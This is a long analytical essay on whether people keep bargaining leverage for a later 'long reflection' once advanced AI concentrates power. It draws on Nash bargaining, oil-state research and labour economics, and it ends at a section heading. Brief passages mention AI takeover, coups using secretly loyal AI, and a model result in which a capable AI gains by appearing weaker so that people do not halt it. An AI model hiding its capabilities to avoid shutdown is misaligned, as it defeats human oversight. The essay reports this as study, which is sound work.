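# Whether people keep their bargaining power once advanced AI concentrates power

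## The argument that postponing value questions forfeits leverage

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Some philosophers divide the work it requires into two stages. First, people make the AI safe. Once it is safe, they hold a value deliberation, an organised process in which people with different values work out what the AI should ultimately serve. The best-known version of this second stage is the "long reflection", whose main advocates are the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill.

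Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), as quoted in the forum post *What is existential security?*, proposes that humanity first reach existential security, then hold the long reflection, and then achieve its potential. Existential security means that the risk of extinction, or of some other permanent ruin, is very low. Proposed lengths for the long reflection range from "centuries" to millions of years, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection*. In an interview quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill pictured perhaps ten billion people debating for ten thousand years. He says that anyone about to commit to a career should think about it for at least a few minutes, and that tens of thousands of years is the equivalent for a civilisation that may last billions of years.

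The motive for postponing value questions is humility about present moral beliefs. MacAskill's example is Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but still thought slavery was justified, because he believed some people could live well only if others were enslaved. Later generations will probably find equally bad errors in our moral beliefs. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill applies the same point to politics. The ideal societies that philosophers have designed since Plato mostly look dystopian now, and one designed today would probably fare no better. AI makes such mistakes more serious because it might let one generation fix its values in place permanently, which this literature calls lock-in. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), MacAskill writes that if lock-in is coming anyway, people should push for values that are open-minded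 and "morally exploratory". He also has a more political reason, which is that people who disagree about the good life can still agree to keep their options open and think further. The long reflection therefore gives rival camps something to cooperate on now.

On the question of where societies ought to be going, MacAskill says in another interview in MichaelA's collection that "the key thing is to punt it". He separates this question from the control problem, which is how to get AI systems to do what their operators want. He also rejects telling obedient AI systems to find out what is right and then do it. AI could supply arguments and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, but people would keep the judgement or hand it over only gradually. The objection starts from the fact that this plan works only if a great many people still have a say when the reflection is due to start.

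### The objection in seven steps

The holder is the company, state or small group that controls the decisive AI capability. The many are everyone outside the holder's group whose interests and values later decisions would affect. The objection is that the many have leverage today but may have none when the deliberation is supposed to happen. Leverage here means being able to get better terms by credibly threatening to withhold something or to impose a cost.

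1. The many can insist on being included now because those who rule and produce need their labour, votes and cooperation.
2. Advanced AI can replace what the many provide.
3. One developer or state may gain a decisive capability advantage: an AI lead large enough to prevail over all others combined, whether or not they cooperate.
4. A holder who needs nobody can ignore everybody.
5. A later value deliberation then happens only if the holder chooses it.
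6. Earlier promises do not change this unless something enforces them.
7. So whatever the many want guaranteed, they must secure before the shift.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, supports the first step in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that democracy is ultimately backed by the economy's need for the population as a whole, and he worries that its implicit social contract may stop working once that need has gone. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs give a longer list of what has helped people keep a stake in the institutions they live under: their work, their market power, their military service, and governments' need for their cooperation. They add that rulers have also depended on a coalition of generals, intelligence services and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them. Loyal AI systems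 could replace that coalition as well.

The size of past projects shows why replacing human workers with AI would matter so much. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to *Extreme power concentration* by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that publishes research on global problems. A project of that size has to convince its workers that the work is good, or at least tolerable. With an AI workforce, a small group could carry out such a project without having to convince workers.

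Replacement and a decisive lead could each arrive without the other. Suppose AI takes over most human work while several developers stay roughly level. Each developer still has to take its rivals into account, but that may do little for most people. Amodei warns that evenly matched powers could each repress their own populations. Suppose instead that one developer pulls far ahead, perhaps because its AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, but it still needs people to run power stations and repair data centres. Those people could withhold their labour, so the developer's lead is not yet decisive in the sense of step 3. The holder in step 4 depends on neither workers nor its rivals' restraint.

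The objection leaves open what such a holder would do. The wording in step 4 is "can ignore", and step 5 only identifies who chooses. According to 80,000 Hours, concentrated power might well mean less moral reflection, since those in charge could impose their existing worldview without ever questioning it. But in the same profile, 80,000 Hours grants that rulers who cared about getting things right might reflect more than an ordinary, divided world would, though from a narrower range of experience. The objection is compatible with either outcome. Even if the holder convenes a worldwide deliberation and abides by the result, everyone else will have had no means of insisting on it.

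MacAskill comes close to step 6. He suggests, as one possible arrangement, dividing the universe into ten billion shares, one for each person alive, and letting people trade them. He guesses that each share might come to a thousand galaxies. He mentions in passing that there are questions about whether anyone could enforce this division into the future, and that some arguments suggest they could. The objection depends heavily on this point, because if nobody can enforce a share, whoever holds power decides what it is worth.

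Earlier critics of the long reflection mostly made a different argument. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker argues that making the world safe would take a new geopolitical order, and that whether to create one is the sort of decision the reflection was meant to consider. On that view, people cannot postpone the big questions even if they want to. The leverage objection is that even if people could postpone them, most would have less bargaining power when the questions came up again. Lukas Gloor came closer to this in a 2018 essay on reducing future suffering, which MichaelA also excerpts. Gloor says that leaving moral questions to later generations works well if thoughtful altruists who are willing to change course control the future, and that in that case most of the bad futures have already been averted. He was worried about things going badly wrong before compassionate people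 gained control. The seven steps describe one way this might happen.

### Seizure, gradual loss and AI takeover

The objection does not cover every way people can lose their say over the future. Bales begins *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* by distinguishing three. A group of humans might use AI to seize power from everyone else. The spread of AI might make the world so complex that people struggle to understand it or shape what happens. Or AI systems might themselves seize power, which Bales calls takeover and examines in the rest of the paper.

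A seizure of power by a few people is the most dramatic case the objection covers. 80,000 Hours describes a military coup carried out with AI systems trained to obey an official instead of the law, or with systems that someone has secretly made loyal to himself. Amodei fears a drone army that a handful of people could operate without anyone else's cooperation.

People can lose influence gradually without anyone seizing power. Bales's example depends on complexity, but the version that matters most for leverage is financial. Elections continue and governments keep their names, while AI companies come to supply most of the tax revenue. Officials then have less reason of their own to care whether citizens are healthy, productive or content. For much of this process, there may be no single holder of power. Most people lose influence to a loose set of firms and agencies that need them a little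 less every year.

The public could lose its bargaining power so gradually that it would be hard to name the year it happened. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, whose systems learn in 2029 to do AI research as well as human scientists. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a classified council. Apex secures three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisors. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president tries to block an Apex merger, but the attempt fails after the council's economic models predict collapse. By 2035 the executives could take over openly but don't need to, because their systems already draft most of the proposals and filter what other council members see.

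The objection assumes that AI does what its controllers intend, so it doesn't cover takeover by the AI systems themselves. If the systems pursued their own aims, the people supposedly in power would have lost control along with everyone else, and bargaining among humans would settle very little. MacAskill's proposal makes the same assumption, since reflection starts only after people have solved the control problem. The objection is therefore about who would be in a position to demand the second stage, reflection, even if the first stage fully succeeded.

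The assumption does remove one thing that might restrain a real holder of power. 80,000 Hours points out that power-seeking people who doubt their AI systems may hesitate to use them in a power grab, for fear that the systems will turn on them. The assumption also determines whose loss is at issue. Bales uses "disenfranchisement" for the condition in which humans as a species lack influence over the shape of civilisation. A world that one dictator runs with obedient machines is close to the worst case by the objection's standard, but it is not disenfranchised in his sense, because a human is still deciding.

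### Which steps are empirical and which conceptual

The first three steps are empirical. Step 1 is the causal claim that rulers and employers include people because they need them, and not mainly out of conviction, law or habit. Historical and political evidence bears on it. Step 2 concerns technology and economics, and "replace" means different things for labour and for votes. AI can replace labour by doing the work, but it cannot cast anyone's vote, so for votes the claim has to be that AI removes rulers' reasons for respecting the result. Step 3 is a forecast, but only that a decisive advantage may arise. The conclusion is therefore advice about a risk, and someone can accept it without expecting that advantage to arise.

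Step 4 is conceptual. It nearly follows from the meaning of leverage, because you have nothing to threaten someone with if they need nothing from you and you cannot make them worse off. Whether any company or state will ever be in that position is again an empirical question, which belongs to steps 2 and 3. Step 5 applies step 4 to the decision to hold a deliberation.

Step 6 combines a conceptual claim with a factual one. The conceptual claim is that a promise does not by itself change what the promiser will later be able or want to do. The factual question is whether anything, such as courts, rival states or technical safeguards, could hold a future holder of power to its word. Step 7 is a practical conclusion that applies only to people who want a guarantee. People willing to trust the holder can accept all the earlier steps and still postpone the value questions.

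The conclusion is also compatible with much of the original proposal, because the many could secure a procedure early and still leave the value questions open. MacAskill leans this way. In an interview that Wiblin summarises, he draws an analogy with the US Constitutional Convention, where the aim is to lock in a deliberative process that allows experiment rather than a particular outcome. In *Viatopia*, he tentatively lists several conditions, including enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the structures for deliberation. Anyone who wants those structures in place before a company or state gains a decisive advantage has in effect accepted step 7. The objection is strongest against plans that also postpone deciding on the procedure, and who takes part in it, until the technology is safe.

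## What bargaining leverage is and how to measure it

Bargaining leverage rests on a credible threat. Suppose a company plans to close a factory and the workers want it kept open. The workers have leverage if they can threaten to stop work at the company's other plants and the directors believe them. Without leverage, they may still influence the decision in other ways. The law may give them a voice by requiring the company to consult them. They may persuade the directors that closing the factory is a mistake. Or the directors may keep it open out of goodwill toward the town.

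Legal rights are harder to classify. A worker with a contract can sue, but the contract gives her leverage only because a court can make the company pay. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, applies this reasoning to laws meant to protect people from much more capable AI. Such laws work only as long as someone can and will enforce them, so they depend heavily on what the enforcer cares about. The paper models bargaining between humanity and AI systems, but Mohseni adds that if AI remains a tool, the other party is whoever controls it, so most of his results also apply to bargaining with the people in control.

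The more familiar phrase "bargaining power" can be circular. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, points out that it may mean only that "negotiations are won by those who win". Wealth, strength and skill do not always help. Before wage talks, union officials sometimes stir up their members so much that the officials could not accept a low offer or prevent the strike that would follow it. Otherwise, the employer might doubt that anyone would start a costly strike over a few cents an hour.

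### Fallbacks and the Nash solution

A party's fallback, which bargaining theory calls the disagreement point, is what it gets if the talks fail. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how much two people should each expect to gain from a chance to cooperate. He set three conditions for the outcome. There must be no other available outcome that both would prefer. If their positions are symmetrical, they must gain equally. And removing options they would not have chosen anyway must not change the result. Nash proved that the only outcome that meets all three conditions is the one that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks.

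When the parties are dividing money, the rule is simple. Let T be the total they can produce together, H what the holder gets alone and M what the many get alone. If the many receive x, the product of the gains is (x − M)(T − x − H), which is largest when the two gains are equal. The many therefore get

M + (T − H − M)/2.

In Nash's bargaining model, each side gets what it would have without an agreement, plus half the surplus the agreement creates. The split is even because Nash assumes the two sides are equally good at bargaining.

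The numbers below are invented to illustrate the method.

| | Total with agreement | Holder alone | The many alone | Surplus | Holder gets | The many get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 20 | 10 | 70 | 55 | 45 |
| After AI | 1,000 | 985 | 10 | 5 | 987.5 | 12.5 |
| After AI, if the many can destroy 300 | 1,000 | 685 | 10 | 305 | 837.5 | 162.5 |

Today the holder needs the many. Agreement adds 70 to what the two sides could produce separately, and the many get half of that plus the 10 they could produce alone, or 45 in total. After AI the economy is ten times as large, but the many get little more than a quarter of what they had, because the holder can now produce nearly everything without them. If what the holder could produce without them had grown only tenfold, like the economy, from 20 to 200, the many would get 405, so growth itself does not cause their loss. Mohseni reaches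 a similar result. In his model, whether exchange alone can keep people better off than before AI depends on how much the AI still needs them, and greater productivity makes no difference by itself.

The last row needs a later theory, because Nash's original model covers only cases in which neither side can affect the other without its consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the model to threats. Suppose the many can destroy 300 of what the holder would have had alone, without losing anything themselves. Threatening to do so lowers the holder's fallback to 685, and the many get 162.5 without destroying anything.

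Carrying out a threat would usually hurt the many too. They then gain half the difference between the harm to the other side and their own loss, so they would still get 157.5 if they lost their own 10. It is harder to tell whether they would carry out the threat once talks had failed. According to Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties deal repeatedly than in Nash's one-off game.

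The harm the many can threaten also has to grow with the economy for them to keep their share. If the total rose to 10,000 and the holder could produce 9,985 alone, a threat to destroy 300 would still bring the many 162.5, but their share of the total would fall from 16% to under 2%.

The holder can make threats too. If it could take away the 10 that the many produce on their own, they would settle for 7.5 after AI, which is less than they would have if the holder left them alone. Mohseni stresses that a peaceful agreement can leave the weaker side worse off than if the two had never met. The stronger side wouldn't need violence to bring this about, since it might outbid everyone else for land, energy and materials.

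Leverage can therefore come from being needed, having a good fallback or being able to do harm, and AI can change each one separately. Automation makes people less needed. Cheap AI tools might improve their fallback by letting them produce more on their own. If the many could produce 30 alone today instead of 10, they would get 55 instead of 45. New weapons or surveillance could make it easier or harder for them to do harm. A later section covers which threats they might keep.

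### One worker and all workers together

The example treats the many as a single party, although they are billions of people. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951, divides a joint gain among any number of members. Each member's share is the amount their arrival adds to output, averaged over every order in which the members could join. Suppose a holder and two workers can produce 60, and the holder needs only one of the workers. A worker raises output only by arriving after the holder and before the other worker. That happens in one of the six possible orders, so each worker's share is 10 and the holder's is 40. If the two workers form a union and act as one, the union's share is 30, compared with the total of 20 they would get separately.

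The difference is much larger with more workers. If any one of 99 workers could do the job, their shares add up to 0.6, while a union of all 99 would still get 30. Groups do even worse in Mohseni's result. If a holder can buy the same input from several identical groups, the groups undercut one another until each gets only its fallback, however badly the holder needs the input.

Now suppose production requires both workers. Either can stop it alone, so each one's share rises to 20. A chokepoint is an input made by so few suppliers that any one of them can hold up everyone who needs it. In an example Mohseni computes, a small group that controls what the AI depends on stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent. The rest of the population has to rely on goodwill much earlier. So a holder may still depend heavily on some people while most people have no leverage over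 it.

Acting together is difficult. Suppose every worker would gain 50 from a successful strike, and each striker would lose 5 by taking part. A worker whose participation wouldn't change the result does better by staying at work while the others strike. If everyone reasons this way, nobody strikes. This free riding is probably a worse problem for the many than for a trade union, because a fair value deliberation would benefit billions of people whether or not they had helped to secure it.

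Employers have a similar problem. Workers are also customers, so when one firm replaces its staff with AI, every firm loses some sales. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), each firm replaces all its workers in the limiting case where every task is equally easy to automate, even though all the firms would earn more if they all automated less. A voluntary agreement would not last, because each firm would gain by breaking it. Workers therefore can't count on employers' shared need for customers to protect their jobs.

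Organisation can reduce free riding. Schelling mentions that when unions pool their strike funds, each union has less reason to avoid a strike, which makes its threat easier to believe. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues for collective bargaining because AI may reward investors for pooling their capital and handing decisions to a few people or AI agents. But a holder can try to divide the many by offering some of them a separate deal. In the bargaining theory of Ray and Vohra (2024), an agreement must give a subgroup at least what it could secure by leaving. If the subgroup already gets more than that, its threat to leave brings it nothing extra. A fallback works differently, because a party gets a share of the surplus on top of it.

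### Asking for a seat instead of a share

So far the many have asked for part of the economy's output. In the leverage objection, they ask for a say in what advanced AI should ultimately serve. Even a worldwide deliberation might take up very little of the holder's material resources, but it could greatly reduce the holder's control. Suppose the holder values its plans at 600 and sees a 30% chance that the deliberation will overrule them. Agreeing then means an expected loss of 180. After AI, the holder can have 985 without any agreement, so an agreement can add at most 15. The holder would refuse the deliberation even if the many handed over everything they produced. If the many could destroy 300, refusing would leave the holder with 685, and it would have good reason to accept.

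Mohseni derives a more general condition. Let α be the weight that the stronger side gives to the weaker side's welfare, from 0 for none to 1 for complete devotion. Let c be the weight that the weaker side gives to control as opposed to consumption, ρ the chance that it would use full control to overrule the stronger side, and g the value of the goal at stake. Suppose the stronger side has nearly all the bargaining power, and that no gain in consumption can make up for losing all control. Then the weaker side ends up better off than before AI only if

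α ≥ ρg/(ρg + c).

If g is 1 and c is 0.5, a 10% chance of being overruled requires α to be at least 0.17, while a 90% chance requires at least 0.64. The more likely deliberation is to change the holder's plans, the more the holder has to care about other people to accept it. A holder might readily agree to an advisory assembly it could ignore. It might also pay everyone a generous income because, as Mohseni accepts, people who care only about consumption become cheap to satisfy as the economy grows.

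Money is easier to divide than control. Schelling warns that bargaining examples from economics mostly involve things people can split or pay each other for. He imagines two neighbours who would each give eight hours a week to have a scout troop, but a scoutmaster has to give ten. They may never get a troop, because one person must do the whole job and it is awkward for the other to repay him in gardening. Similarly, two parties can't both have the final say on the same question, although they can bargain over seats, vetoes and the agenda.

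Schelling also shows that a party can sometimes do better by linking two negotiations. The many would have a stronger position if, instead of negotiating over the deliberation separately, they made it a condition of providing something the holder still needed, such as their labour or a building permit.

### A pensioner, a child and a conscript

Some people with a stake in the future, such as pensioners, have no labour to withhold. If politicians need pensioners' votes, each pensioner shares in the group's leverage, though a single vote will almost never decide an election. A legal right to a pension is not leverage in itself, because if the government stopped paying, pensioners would need a court or an electorate that could make it start again.

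Bargaining leverage requires being needed and being able to refuse. A small child has none because, although her country may need her as a future worker and taxpayer, she can't threaten to withhold work she might do in twenty years. Many children still live well, but they depend on the affection of adults, who often do have leverage as workers and voters. The worry about advanced AI is that most adults could become just as dependent on someone else's goodwill.

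An army needs its conscripts, but the state can imprison a conscript who refuses to serve. In Nash's terms, the state has lowered his fallback, so he may accept danger and low pay. The army can easily do without one man, but if a whole regiment refuses, the army may lose a battle, and the state will find it much harder to punish them all.

### What the model assumes

Nash assumes that each side knows exactly what the other wants. In practice, only the holder may know how well it could manage without the many. If the many believe it could produce only 20 alone when it could produce 985, they may demand far too much and get no agreement. The holder may also have reason to hide how well it could manage alone. Mohseni shows that if people would halt a highly capable AI once they recognised it, such an AI can gain by appearing weaker than it is. A company that expected regulators to stop it would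 have a similar motive.

The even split is also less certain than the range of possible deals. Schelling argues that when many deals are better for both sides than no deal, the outcome depends on tactics. A buyer willing to pay $20,000 for a house might get it for $16,000 by making a binding $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than that. In the example, skilful bargaining could get the many up to 80 today but no more than 15 after AI, or 315 if they could also destroy 300. The fall in their leverage after AI does not depend on an equal split.

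An equal split may overstate the share the many would get. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) proposes a model in which the more risk-averse side gets a smaller share. People with little to live on probably have more to fear from failed talks. Rasmusen adds that Nash's conditions extend to any number of parties, but that economists have no standard model of how more than two would reach the result.

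The model also assumes that both sides keep their agreement, but a holder who no longer needs the many may have no reason to do so.

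## Labour: the political power that comes from being needed

The first step of the leverage objection is that people have a say because those in power need them. Those in power need most adults for their work and the tax they pay on it.

1. A government with no other large source of income lives on taxes.
2. It collects more when people produce more, so it gains by paying for schools, roads and fair courts.
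3. Productive people can strike, emigrate or hide what they earn, and forcing them to work well is expensive.
4. The government therefore has to bargain with them, and one thing they ask for is a say in how it spends their money.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on what AI may do to this bargain, applies the same reasoning to companies. Silicon Valley firms have offered engineers free meals and laundry service because the engineers could easily leave for a competitor.

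Some historical evidence supports this account. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, cites historians who trace demands for representation in early modern England and France to the crown's attempts to raise taxes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, attribute public schooling and wider political rights to states' need for educated workers and motivated soldiers. But Ross also quotes John Waterbury, who saw little sign that taxation in the Middle East had led people to demand that governments account for their spending. Waterbury found that heavy taxes there caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but did not create pressure for democracy.

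Step 2 can also happen without step 4. A ruler may train thousands of engineers because he wants what they produce, and still imprison any who criticise him. They get a say only if he thinks punishing them would hurt him more than giving way.

### When governments live on oil

Oil states offer a test of this account because their governments can collect a large income without most people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states, where a rent is income from controlling something scarce, beyond the cost of supplying it. If the account is right, these governments should be less democratic than others in equally rich countries.

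Ross scored democracy from 0 to 10 in 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, and tested how well a country's fuel exports, as a share of its economy, predicted its score five years later. He controlled for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and how democratic the country already was. A rise of one standard deviation in oil exports went with a drop of 0.49 points. For a country as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria was in the 1990s, the estimated loss was 1.5 points. Exports of food and other crops were not linked to a similar drop. This supports the labour account, because farming employs far more people than drilling does for the same export income.

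Ross's direct test of the tax mechanism supports it less strongly. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits and goods were more democratic, but including that share in the model reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%. The link between taxes and democracy also faded when he allowed two or three years for taxes to have an effect instead of one. Some of the remaining effect of oil may come from spending, since a ruler with oil money can buy off or lock up people even if he still needs some of their work. Adding government spending to the model reduced the oil effect by 7%, and adding military spending reduced it by 6%.

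A more basic doubt is whether oil causes any of this. Countries with oil differ from countries without it in many other ways, including their histories and neighbours. One remedy is to compare each country only with itself at other times, a method known as fixed effects. Ross mentions in a footnote that oil's effect stopped being statistically significant when he tried this. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) relied mainly on this method, using data that went back to 1800 and covered a much longer period than Ross's. It found no general tendency for resource wealth to make countries less democratic.

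Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. They found no strong evidence of a resource curse before the 1970s, but a pronounced one from about 1980. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies kept most of the profit from oil outside the West. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil income became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democracies at more than twice the rate of those with it. The later effect remains when they use fixed effects.

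The timing fits the labour account well, since oil seems to do its political damage once the money reaches the government without passing through the population. But the dispute isn't settled. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, by O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, used several methods of following countries over time and found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on democracy. And the result in *The Big Oil Change* is mainly about dictatorships that remain dictatorships, whereas the leverage objection requires that people who already have a say would lose it.

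### From the resource curse to the intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue that AI able to do nearly all human work would give governments and companies the incentives of an oil state. They compare AI with oil because AI takes enormous capital to develop and a few companies and states will probably control it. As companies replaced their staff with AI, less tax revenue would come from wages and more from AI companies and their largest customers. Educating children would no longer raise future revenue, so governments would lose their financial reason to do it.

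They also suggest tracking the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on AI companies. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, and oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They say the curse is taking hold once taxes on AI companies reach shares like these.

They expect the curse to be stronger than its oil version for two reasons. Oil states still need people to staff their armies and ministries, whereas AI and robots might do that work too. Oil, unlike AI, also runs out, which gives a government some reason to prepare its people for other jobs.

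One weakness in the comparison with oil is that AI companies can collect rents only if customers have few alternatives. If a dozen companies sold equally good AI, competition would push prices down towards cost, and much of the gain would go to whoever used the AI. That would help ordinary people only if they had something to use it for. The owners of land, power stations and chip factories might collect the rents instead, and the government would tax those rents. So competition among AI companies would change who gets rich without necessarily making the government need its people again.

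Drago and Laine's evidence shows that this kind of income does not determine how a government treats its people. They quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money. Neither government's treatment of its people can be explained by a need for their taxes. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to how much rulers fear revolt, which the next section covers.

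### Norway, Alaska and people who don't work

Some governments have shared resource wealth widely. Norway's oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per Norwegian. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Governments could presumably share AI wealth in the same way.

*The Intelligence Curse* replies, citing the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, that Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials and a critical press long before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Alaska was likewise part of a democracy before its oil boom. This reply concedes that good institutions can prevent the curse, so the curse is not inevitable. It also fits the advice to act early, because the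 institutions came before the money.

Norway is a weaker precedent than it looks, however, because its government has always needed its people. Fuel exports were about 13% of its economy in 1995, compared with 46% in Kuwait, according to Ross. Most of Norway's public revenue still comes from other sources, and the country needs people to teach its children and staff its hospitals. Norway shows that a democracy can share a windfall while it depends on its workers, but no country has yet tried to do so after that dependence ended.

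Another objection is that democracies already support people who contribute no labour, such as pensioners and people too disabled to work, and few voters want to end that support. But these groups, like children, depend on working adults, who would lose their own leverage if AI replaced them.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine give three reasons why states have come to treat people better over the past few centuries: moral change since the Enlightenment, growing wealth, and the advantage of having free and educated workers. AI would remove the third, but it would increase wealth, and its effect on morals is hard to predict. A rich society with humane values might go on supporting everyone indefinitely. The essay *The benevolence of the butcher* objects that a basic income in such a society would depend on goodwill. Its recipients could not threaten to strike, because nobody would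 want their labour.

How far incentives override conviction is uncertain. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine admit that culture and institutions change slowly, but argue that over the long run societies come to resemble whatever competes best. One of their examples is ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield until iron, which was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, spread power more widely. That change took generations, so a state with a strong democratic tradition might stay generous long after it stopped needing workers. Even that may be too short for a deliberation that is supposed to last centuries.

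### When money can replace talent

Laine had already made a related argument under the name L Rudolf L (2024), in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly whatever people can. Laine thinks money will matter more in such a world, not less as many people assume, because AI lets the owners of capital get results without hiring anyone.

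At present, talent is surprisingly hard to buy. The later version of the argument in *The Intelligence Curse* gives three reasons. Investors who aren't good scientists have trouble recognising one, good scientists are rare, and the best people often care more about their work than about money, so they may turn down a rich employer whose project they dislike. Investors therefore pay a great deal for a stake in a few talented founders. An AI scientist would remove all three difficulties, since anyone with enough computing power could run as many copies as they wanted and choose what they worked on.

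The tax argument is mostly about ordinary workers as a group, but talent has also let individuals without money gain power. Such people often push for change because the existing order did little for them. If capital can buy better work than any person can do, talent will no longer bring them power. In the best case that Drago and Laine describe, society looks like a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but a family's position depends on what it owned before AI took over the work.

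The argument assumes that property rights hold. If one company or state gained a decisive capability advantage, it could ignore shareholders as easily as workers. Laine's unequal society is therefore an alternative to rule by one company or state, and it should give little comfort to shareholders who expect that kind of rule.

### Whether consumers would keep any influence

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people lost their influence as workers, they would probably lose their influence as consumers too. Consumers have influence because companies need someone to buy what they make, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy. But most people can spend because they earn, and about 60% of national income goes to pay for labour. If wages fall and nothing replaces them, people lose the ability to strike and to boycott at about the same time.

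The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable or even grow richer, perhaps through shares or government payments, but control a shrinking part of a much larger economy. Almost all production could eventually serve purposes unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI companies or AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment would be enough to support the leverage objection, and it would be harder to notice because ordinary measures of prosperity would all be rising.

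A basic income would keep people spending, but it would restore little leverage. Companies competing for that money would still care what people wanted to buy, but whoever funded the payments would lose nothing if people stopped buying. The funder would be like a shop that hands out vouchers and accepts no other payment. Its customers can choose between bread and cheese, but they can't threaten the shop by staying away, because it would save the cost of what they would have taken.

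Such an economy would still have final customers, but they would not have to be ordinary households. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine expect states to want territory and security, and rich individuals to want anything from pleasure to a colony on Mars. Companies would sell land, energy and machines to these buyers and to one another.

*Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests that people's bargaining position could weaken before AI replaces them. If companies and students expect AI to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to spend years training for it. Fewer people then acquire the skills, which makes switching to AI more attractive. The paper assumes that governments would not redistribute income on an unprecedented scale. It also allows that AI systems themselves might end up directing the economy, a possibility the leverage objection leaves out.

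### Whether human work would keep its value

Tabarrok, in *AGI will not make labor worthless*, disputes the premise that these arguments share. He writes that workers have received 50% to 60% of national income for at least 200 years, even though machines now do almost everything people did for a living in 1800. When machines make one product cheaper, people have more to spend on others, and some of those still need workers. Machines also make the remaining workers more productive, and new tasks appear. Kulveit and colleagues accept that labour's share has been stable, but argue that earlier machines replaced people in narrow tasks and left them to move on to harder ones, while AI might be able to do the harder ones as well.

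Tabarrok's other argument is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or cook 50 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook five meals. The AI gives up two reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only a fifth of a report, so it makes sense for the person to cook and the AI to write.

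But comparative advantage does not set the person's wage. If anyone can rent another hour of AI for $1, a meal costs 2 cents, and the person can earn at most 10 cents an hour. If AI is so scarce that an hour costs $1,000, the person could earn up to $100 an hour for the same cooking. Tabarrok relies on this scarcity. He says AI would always face constraints, just as a brilliant professor can't teach and work on an assembly line at the same time. He also points out that less skilled workers have competed for centuries with a growing population of more able people, and that their incomes rose.

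Commenters on Tabarrok's essay replied that comparative advantage guarantees people work but not enough pay to eat. Past competition among people doesn't show whether AI could push wages that low, because skilled human competitors take decades to raise and also have to be fed. If companies can add AI capacity for less than it costs to keep a person alive, they will keep adding it, and wages can fall below subsistence. A more sympathetic commenter noted that top chess players still earn a living although cheap programs beat them easily. Such jobs exist because audiences want to watch people, and they may last. In a passage quoted in the comments, Tabarrok accepts that higher wages are not guaranteed everywhere and always.

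A worker's leverage depends more on the cost of replacing her than on whether she has a job. With AI at $1 an hour, replacing a cook who goes on strike costs the employer 10 cents an hour, about what it was paying her. With AI at $1,000 an hour, the strike would hurt the employer. Limited supplies of chips and electricity may keep AI scarce for some years, and physical work may take longer to automate than office work, so workers could keep real leverage through much of the transition. Tabarrok's argument gives little reason to expect that leverage to last once AI is capable and cheap.

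### Employment in 2025

Early evidence showed a much smaller change in employment than these arguments imply. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found a 13% relative decline in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, while employment among more experienced workers in the same jobs held steady or grew. The decline is large, but it concerns one age group in some occupations, and those workers already have less bargaining power than their experienced colleagues.

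Employment figures are also an imperfect measure of workers' leverage. If a company learned that it could replace its workers, they would be in a weaker position at the next pay talks even if nobody had lost a job. Conversely, a firm that has automated most of a process might come to depend more on the few people who run the rest, which would strengthen their position.

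## Votes, protest and the people who carry out orders

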